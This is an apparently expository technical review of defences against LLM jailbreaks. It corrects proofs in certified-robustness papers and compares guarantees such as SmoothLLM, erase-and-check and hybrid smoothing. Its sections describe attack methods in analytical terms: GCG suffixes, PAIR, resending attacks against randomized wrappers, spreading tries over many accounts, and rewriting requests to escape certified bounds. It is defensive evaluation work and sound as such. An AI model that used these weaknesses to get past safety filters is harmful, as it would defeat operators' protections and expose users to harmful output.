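*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that hides a random part of the user's prompt in each copy and takes a majority vote on whether the model refuses. The operator's instructions always stay visible. The team also fine-tunes the model on prompts with most of the words missing, since chatbots rarely see such prompts. The paper reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens when each copy keeps 70% of the prompt, which would be far better than the two tokens that Chen and colleagues obtained.

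The proof is the same counting argument that Levine and Feizi used for hidden pixels. Let ρ be the probability that a copy shows none of the r tokens that the attacker replaced. The leading label loses at most a share of 1 − ρ and its rival gains at most the same. The lead must therefore be greater than

2(1 − ρ).

However, the theorem requires only a lead greater than 1 − 2ρ. The proof ends with the correct condition but wrongly equates it with the theorem's.

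A small example shows that the printed version is false. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, each copy shows seven of them, and the model refuses unless a particular trigger word appears. It refuses every copy of the original request, so the lead is 1. If an attacker replaces one token with the trigger, the trigger appears in 70% of the copies, and the model complies with most of them. But ρ is 0.3, so the printed theorem requires a lead of only 0.4 and would certify the original request as safe. The correct condition requires a lead of 1.4, which is impossible.

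With the correct condition, ρ has to be above one half even when the vote is unanimous. This gives the following upper limits:

| Share of the prompt kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | none |
| 70% | 8 | none |

The wrong condition doesn't fully explain the reported sizes either. With 100,000 unanimous copies, δ = 0.001 and 70% of the prompt visible, it would allow at most seven replacements. The reported median is eight, and the reported average is about twice as large as seven. The setting that allows six replacements has little practical use, because the model scored only 34% there on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%.

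The proof also assumes that the attacker replaces tokens without adding any. Cheng and colleagues include insertions and deletions in their threat model, but a single inserted token shifts every later token, so the counting argument no longer applies. The certificate therefore does not cover an ordinary adversarial suffix.

The measured results may still be useful. The defence lowered the success rate of GCG on Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, while accuracy on harmless tasks fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. With SmoothLLM, 3.5% of attacks succeeded and accuracy fell to 74.3%. But the comparison omits the fine-tuned model without voting, so the improvement could come mainly from the fine-tuning. These results support the method as an empirical defence, but an operator should ignore the certified radii.

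### Padding the prompt

A suffix makes a prompt longer, which complicates proofs that compare two prompts position by position. *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) handles this by adding dummy tokens. If the wrapper puts 20 dummy tokens at the end of every prompt, a suffix of up to 20 tokens replaces only dummies, and the rest of the prompt stays in place. The certificate covers any suffix that fits the fixed length.

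The method also treats some replacements as smaller than others. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and related words tend to have similar embeddings. The wrapper keeps a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embeddings, so the proof can account for both how many tokens changed and how far their embeddings moved.

This could improve on a plain count, which can guarantee a majority vote against 20 replaced tokens only if each copy shows at most about 3.4% of the prompt. But an attacker who can type any token isn't restricted to small movements. A certificate for arbitrary suffixes has to allow for the largest distance between a dummy token and any token in the vocabulary, while a certificate for small movements covers mainly swaps between similar words. Anyone using the method should therefore check which maximum distance its certificate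 assumes.

### Attacks on text and image together

A picture and a caption can each be harmless alone but harmful together. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify a filter for such pairs in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. The attacker may change up to d tokens and move the image by a straight-line distance of up to ε. The wrapper randomly changes the text and independently adds Gaussian noise to the image.

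Two separate certificates are not enough, as an example with masks shows. Suppose the wrapper masks each token with probability 0.9, the filter flags 99% of the copies, and the threshold is one half. If the attacker replaces five tokens, the flagged share is still at least 0.58. If the attacker instead moves the image by 1.5σ, it is at least 0.80. Each attack alone fails. For both together, the worst case is

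β^d × Φ( Φ⁻¹( (p_A − 1 + β^d) / β^d ) − ε/σ ) ≈ 0.43,

which is below the threshold. The worst filter can use the text change to lose some of its flags and the image change to lose more.

The general theorem sorts the noisy pairs by how much more likely the attack makes them, as in the proofs for text or images alone. Because the image noise is continuous, exactly one cut-off gives the worst filter the required share p_A. The software finds this cut-off by solving an equation in one variable, and repeats this for the possible text attacks. Nearly all the computation is therefore spent running the model on enough noisy pairs to estimate p_A.

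Delattre and colleagues use a threshold well below one half, which makes the certificates larger. With a threshold of 0.1, the filter in the example would withstand the combined attack. But it would also block any honest pair for which more than a tenth of the copies look harmful, so an operator has to measure that share on ordinary traffic. On a set of memes that are harmful only in combination, an earlier approach that samples parts of each input produced no certificates. The theorem does not assume that attacks are fragile, but its limit on the image is again a straight-line distance, which a visible sticker easily exceeds.

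### Comparing the guarantees

| Guarantee | Assumption | Measurement needed | Attack covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM with k | Every suffix with k or more changes fails | k and the suffix length | A suffix of any length, if it is fragile |
| SmoothLLM with k and ε | The attack survives k or more changes with probability at most ε | ε for each attack | A suffix of any length, if ε is right |
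| Erase-and-check | The filter recognises the bare request | Detection rate on unattacked harmful prompts | Up to d added tokens; tests used up to 30 |
| Randomized filter (Chen and colleagues) | The filter can flag a prompt on very few harmful copies | Flagged share for each harmful prompt, and for honest ones | On average about 2 replaced tokens or 6 added ones |
| AdaptDel | The model can label texts with most words missing | Vote share for each text | 6 replacements at 90% deletion, 33 at 98%, for a vote share of 0.99 |
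| Noise-augmented alignment, corrected | The attacker only replaces tokens | Vote share for each prompt | At most 1 token with 30% kept, 6 with 10% |
| Discrete-continuous smoothing | The suffix fits the padding | Vote share under masking and noise | A suffix of fixed length, with limited movement |
| Hybrid smoothing | The filter can use a low threshold | Flagged share for each text–image pair, and for honest ones | d tokens and an image distance ε together |

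A size limit lets the operator check what the guarantee depends on. The operator can test whether a filter recognises harmful requests by collecting and labelling ordinary text. By contrast, k and ε describe attacks, and no test can establish their values for attacks that don't exist yet.

Most of the certified sizes, however, are too small for the attacks that people use. A certificate for six added tokens does not cover a 20-token GCG suffix. SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of such suffixes to about 1% on two models with ten model runs per prompt, whereas the smoothing certificates need thousands. An operator concerned mainly with known attack programs gets more protection from SmoothLLM, although its formula doesn't prove that the protection will last.

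Erase-and-check largely avoids this trade-off for text added at the end of a prompt. With d = 20, it covers suffixes of the usual GCG length and needs 21 runs of a small filter, which take far less compute than ten complete chatbot replies. It offers the better guarantee against this threat if the operator can accept blocking about 2% of harmless prompts. Neither it nor any other method in the table helps when the attacker rewrites the request, because a rewritten request exceeds every size limit and has no suffix to break. An operator can only measure how often those attacks succeed.

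The value of a worst-case guarantee also depends on who can attack. Chen and colleagues point out that the defences they broke almost completely may still be the most practical, because real attackers usually know little about the model and its defences. A company that keeps its model private can reasonably rely more on measured success rates. Anyone who publishes a model's weights should expect attackers with full access and rely only on guarantees that hold against them.

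## Working out what remains in a deployed system

A defence success probability (DSP) applies to one submission of one attacked prompt. In a deployed system, an attacker can submit the prompt again, and the software may differ from the algorithm in the proof. The wrapper must also keep honest users' prompts usable, which limits how much it can alter each copy.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a wrapper makes new random copies for every submission and stops a certain attack with probability D each time. The draws are independent, so it stops all of T submissions with probability Dᵀ. The chance that at least one gets through is

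1 − Dᵀ.

| DSP for one submission | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 63% | > 99.9% | > 99.9% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 10% | 63% | > 99.9% |
| 0.9998 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.999999 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The SmoothLLM formula gives a DSP of 0.9998 for two copies against a very fragile suffix (k = 2, p = 5%). An attacker who keeps resending that suffix needs 5,000 tries on average to succeed.

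Once an attacker has a suffix made with GCG, submitting it 100 times to SmoothLLM takes about seven minutes, and the operator has to run the model ten times for each submission. This weakens Robey and colleagues' argument that the burden of jailbreaking falls mainly on the attacker, which they base on GCG taking about 90 minutes to make one suffix while SmoothLLM answers a prompt in about four seconds.

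To keep the total risk below r over T tries, D must be at least (1 − r)^(1/T), or roughly 1 − r/T. For a 5% risk over 10,000 tries, the wrapper can fail on at most five tries in a million. With k = 4 and p = 5%, meeting that limit takes more than 50 copies instead of ten. With k = 5, no practical number of copies is enough.

The formula assumes that the attack, the model and the settings stay the same, but a real attacker may change the prompt after each reply. The chance of stopping all T attempts is still at least Dᵀ if, regardless of what happened in earlier attempts, every prompt the attacker might send has a DSP of at least D. The average DSP on a test set can't be used as D, because some prompts may fall below it. If 5% of attacks always work and the rest never do, resending the same attack gains nothing, but at least one of 100 different attacks chosen at random will succeed 99.4%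 of the time.

Long conversations have the same problem. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) notes that lower bounds on the chance of a safe reply in each turn multiply across turns, so a bound of 0.99 per turn becomes 0.90 after ten turns. The paper divides conversations into "modes" and separately bounds the chance of staying safe within a mode and the chance of moving safely to another.

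### Fixed draws and retry limits

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "Nag Factor" for the advantage an attacker gains by repeating an attack. It proposes fixing the random seed so that the wrapper makes the same changes every time, and an attack that fails once fails on every repeat. On average over the choice of seed, the fixed version is at least as safe as the random one. The paper claims that this always holds, but with an unlucky seed, an attack that a fresh draw would usually stop works every time.

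Fixing the seed could make it easier for an attacker to design an input against the defence. Lucas and colleagues tested this on three defences for image classifiers, using an attack with full access to the model. Randomized smoothing was equally accurate with fixed and fresh noise once it used about five noisy copies of an image, and a defence based on an energy model performed nearly the same with either. DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and removes it with an image-generating model, kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern and 88% with fresh noise. Alternating between three fixed patterns restored the 88%, but it also gives a persistent attacker three draws of the noise to try. The claim that fixing the noise doesn't reduce robustness is therefore too strong for DiffPure, and the tests didn't include chatbots.

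For text, an operator could calculate the seed from a secret key and the prompt, so that the same prompt always gets the same changes and the attacker can't predict them. The operator must also either fix the chatbot's own random choices or store its reply and reuse it. But any edit to the prompt produces new random draws. If changes to the request don't affect the attack, as the SmoothLLM proof assumes, a 73-character request has 7,227 equally strong variants that differ from it by one character, and each gives the attacker another try.

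Limits on retries help only if the attacker can't get round them. A limit of ten tries per account still allows 10,000 tries from 1,000 accounts. A better limit uses the votes. With k = 4, p = 5% and ten copies, SmoothLLM stops 98.5% of submissions, but 93% of submissions have at least one copy that produces a harmful reply. If the operator suspends an account the first time a blocked submission has such a copy, the attacker's total chance of success with that account is about 1.6%, however many tries the account is allowed. This rule would also suspend honest users. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of honest replies would flag at least one copy for nearly 10% of honest prompts, so an operator would need to wait for several flagged copies before suspending an account.

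### Why certificates behave differently

A certificate covers every attack in a set at once. Its allowed failure probability δ concerns only the samples drawn during certification, so it doesn't grow with the number of attempts. If the certified radius is correct, no attack within it changes the winner of the ideal vote.

However, the deployed software takes a new, finite vote on each try, and that vote can go wrong. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, an attack of length 1.0 could lower the correct label's vote share to 0.63. With two labels, a plain majority vote over 100 copies would then pick the wrong one about 0.3% of the time, and 1,000 tries would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. If the software abstains unless a label gets at least 67 votes, the chance of a wrong answer is about one in a billion per try. An operator who removes the abstention step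 to avoid annoying users therefore loses most of the protection against repeated tries.

Lucas and colleagues observed this effect on CIFAR-10. They ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture, grouped the results and took the most common label in each group. Even with 100 copies per group, accuracy fell below that of the fixed-noise version as the number of tries grew. These were ordinary test pictures, so an attacker who first moved a picture towards a wrong label would succeed more often.

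Repeating an attack doesn't help against a defence without randomness, because the result is the same each time. This is true of Levine and Feizi's band method, which checks every band position. It is also true of erase-and-check with DistilBERT as its filter, but not necessarily with Llama2. If Llama2 randomly misses each harmful request 8% of the time, the probability that at least one of ten submissions of the same request gets past it could be up to 57%.

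### Check which algorithm is running

Robey and colleagues describe a variant of SmoothLLM, TiltedSmoothLLM, that is meant to give honest users better answers. It changes two rules:

- The vote counts as a jailbreak only if more than (N − 1)/N of the copies jailbreak the model, which means all of them.
- If the vote finds no jailbreak, the wrapper sends the *unchanged* prompt to the model and returns that answer.

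With these rules, a k-unstable attack always succeeds, so the DSP is zero whatever the values of N, p and k. If at least one changed copy fails to jailbreak the model, the vote result is "no jailbreak", and the wrapper answers the original prompt, which by definition jailbreaks the model. If all the copies jailbreak the model, the wrapper returns one of the harmful replies.

The result is no better for a chatbot with random replies. Let s be the chance that the unchanged prompt jailbreaks the model, and v the chance that all N copies do. The attack then succeeds with probability

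v + (1 − v)s,

which is never lower than s, the success rate without a defence.

The measured attack success rates are very different. This test used 100 requests from JBB-Behaviors, with p = 5% and ten copies:

| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| GCG | Variant | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
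| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |
| PAIR | Variant | 43% | 2% | 10% | 25% |

The printed rule can't plausibly reduce GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to zero, so the team very probably tested a different rule. The main text and the appendix of the June 2024 version give the same description. The public code of Robey and colleagues contains only the ordinary majority vote, so it doesn't show which rule the team tested. Its main script also prints an undefined variable, so it would stop with an error before saving any results.

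One possible explanation is that the paper reversed the rule. If the wrapper answered the unchanged prompt only when every copy got a compliant reply, and otherwise refused, it would stop most GCG attacks and still give honest users undamaged answers. Lin and colleagues use a similar rule with an ordinary majority. The reversed rule would have a DSP of at least 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ, which is 0.999 for α = 0.5 and ten copies. But the wrapper would refuse an honest prompt if the model refused even one of its copies. If the model refuses 2% of damaged honest prompts, the wrapper would refuse 18% of honest prompts.

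Anyone who deploys SmoothLLM should therefore read the code that produces the final answer. PandaGuard's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm*, an independent implementation, takes the ordinary majority vote and chooses its answer from the stored replies to changed copies, as the proof requires. A simple test can detect the dangerous printed variant. The tester replaces the chatbot with a dummy program that returns "harmful" for one exact prompt and "safe" for everything else, then submits that prompt. Ordinary SmoothLLM should practically always return "safe", provided the prompt is long enough for the wrapper to change it, whereas the printed variant returns "harmful" every time.

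The code should also judge as much of each reply as the proof assumes. For PAIR attacks, the public code generates only 100 tokens per reply. A deployed chatbot writes longer answers, and a reply that begins harmlessly may become harmful after the judge's cut-off. The public code sets no random seed, so every submission gets fresh random draws and the repetition formula applies.

### The cost to honest users

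Ordinary SmoothLLM always answers from a damaged copy of the prompt, even when nobody is attacking. Robey and colleagues measured the effect on PIQA, which has two possible answers per question. With p = 5% and 20 copies, Vicuna's score fell from 77.4% to 71.9%, and Llama2's fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Those often-quoted figures are for contiguous patches. The usual DSP formula is for character swaps, which lowered the scores to 66.1% for Vicuna and 64.3% for Llama2. Guessing gives 50%, so swaps removed nearly half of Llama2's advantage over it. The loss was worse on OpenBookQA, a science test with four possible answers, where Llama2 fell from 33.8% to 24.8% and Vicuna from 33.1% to 23.2%, about the 25% expected from guessing. The paper describes the defended and undefended scores on this test as particularly close, but the undefended scores were only about eight points above guessing.

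PIQA scores rose with the number of copies. This is surprising, because SmoothLLM returns the reply to a single damaged copy, however many it makes. The scores may come from a vote over the answers, which is possible for multiple-choice questions but not for ordinary conversation. If so, the drop in quality for chatbot users could be closer to the result for two copies, where Llama2 scored 55.1% with swaps at p = 5%.

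These measurements date from 2023 and 2024, but tests from 2026 also show large drops in performance. Lin and colleagues found that SmoothLLM nearly halved Vicuna's instruction-following score, and Cheng and colleagues found that it lowered Llama-3's accuracy on harmless tasks by about 22 points.

Perturbing the prompt lowers the model's accuracy, which limits the perturbation rate and therefore the DSP. The next table shows Llama2's PIQA scores under swaps and the DSP from the corrected formula, calculated for ten copies, a prompt of 168 characters and a suffix of 95.

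| p | Characters overwritten | PIQA score | DSP, k = 2 | DSP, k = 4 | DSP, k = 5 | DSP, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 76.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 3 | 66.5% | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 8 | 62.1% | > 0.9999 | 0.985 | 0.62 | < 0.0001 |
| 10% | 16 | not reported | > 0.9999 | > 0.9999 | > 0.9999 | 0.99 |

Robey and colleagues call the loss manageable up to p = 5%. An operator who accepts that limit has no useful guarantee for a suffix that takes five or more changes to break. Extra copies can't replace a higher p when α is below one half. A DSP of 0.99 for k = 8 requires p = 10%, and scores on an instruction-following test kept falling roughly linearly as p rose.

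### Bounds on how often a model produces harm

Some recent papers state probabilities that look like a DSP but measure something different. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. The randomness comes from sampling the model's reply, and there is no attacker.

The simpler of the two methods the paper combines is to generate many replies, count the harmful ones and calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval for the harm rate. If none of n replies is harmful, the 95% interval runs from zero to about 3.7/n. Supporting a harm rate below one in a million would therefore take about 3.7 million replies, all of them harmless.

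The new method finds a lower bound above zero on the probability of a harmful reply. All possible replies to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the token probabilities along its path. The search explores the branches that look most likely to become harmful, guided by the difference between the model's internal activations for harmful and harmless replies. Whenever a classifier marks a partial reply as harmful, the search adds that branch's probability to a running total. Unexplored branches can only increase the true probability, so the total is a valid lower bound even when the search is poorly guided. The bound needs no confidence level, but it depends on the classifier and assumes that a harmful beginning makes the whole reply harmful.

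In one test, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B about the ingredients of an explosive. Their crude classifier marked a reply as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. With 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful reply and gave an interval of 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. With the same budget, the tree search gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million. Even at that lower bound, if users asked the question a million times, there would be about a 35% chance that at least one reply contained a listed name.

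The paper leaves distributions of prompts to future work. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) bounds the chance of a catastrophic reply when conversations come from a stated distribution. Its framework, C³LLM, links questions with similar meanings in a graph and generates conversations by moving through the graph at random. One version adapts its path to the model's refusals. According to a plain-language summary with the same title, a judge based on ChatGPT labels the replies, and the Clopper–Pearson method turns the counts into bounds. The certified lower bound reached 70% for the worst model.

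A lower bound on the average harm rate also applies to an attacker who can send any conversation in the distribution. The attacker can choose the most effective conversation, which works at least as often as the average. If the average harm rate is at least 70%, that conversation succeeds at least 70% of the time.

An upper bound on the average harm rate across a distribution of conversations doesn't limit an attacker's success rate. Suppose the distribution contains a million equally likely conversations, one of which always produces harm while the rest never do. The average harm rate is one in a million, but an attacker who finds the harmful conversation succeeds every time. A small upper bound for a fixed prompt has the same limitation, because adding a suffix creates a different prompt, to which the bound doesn't apply.
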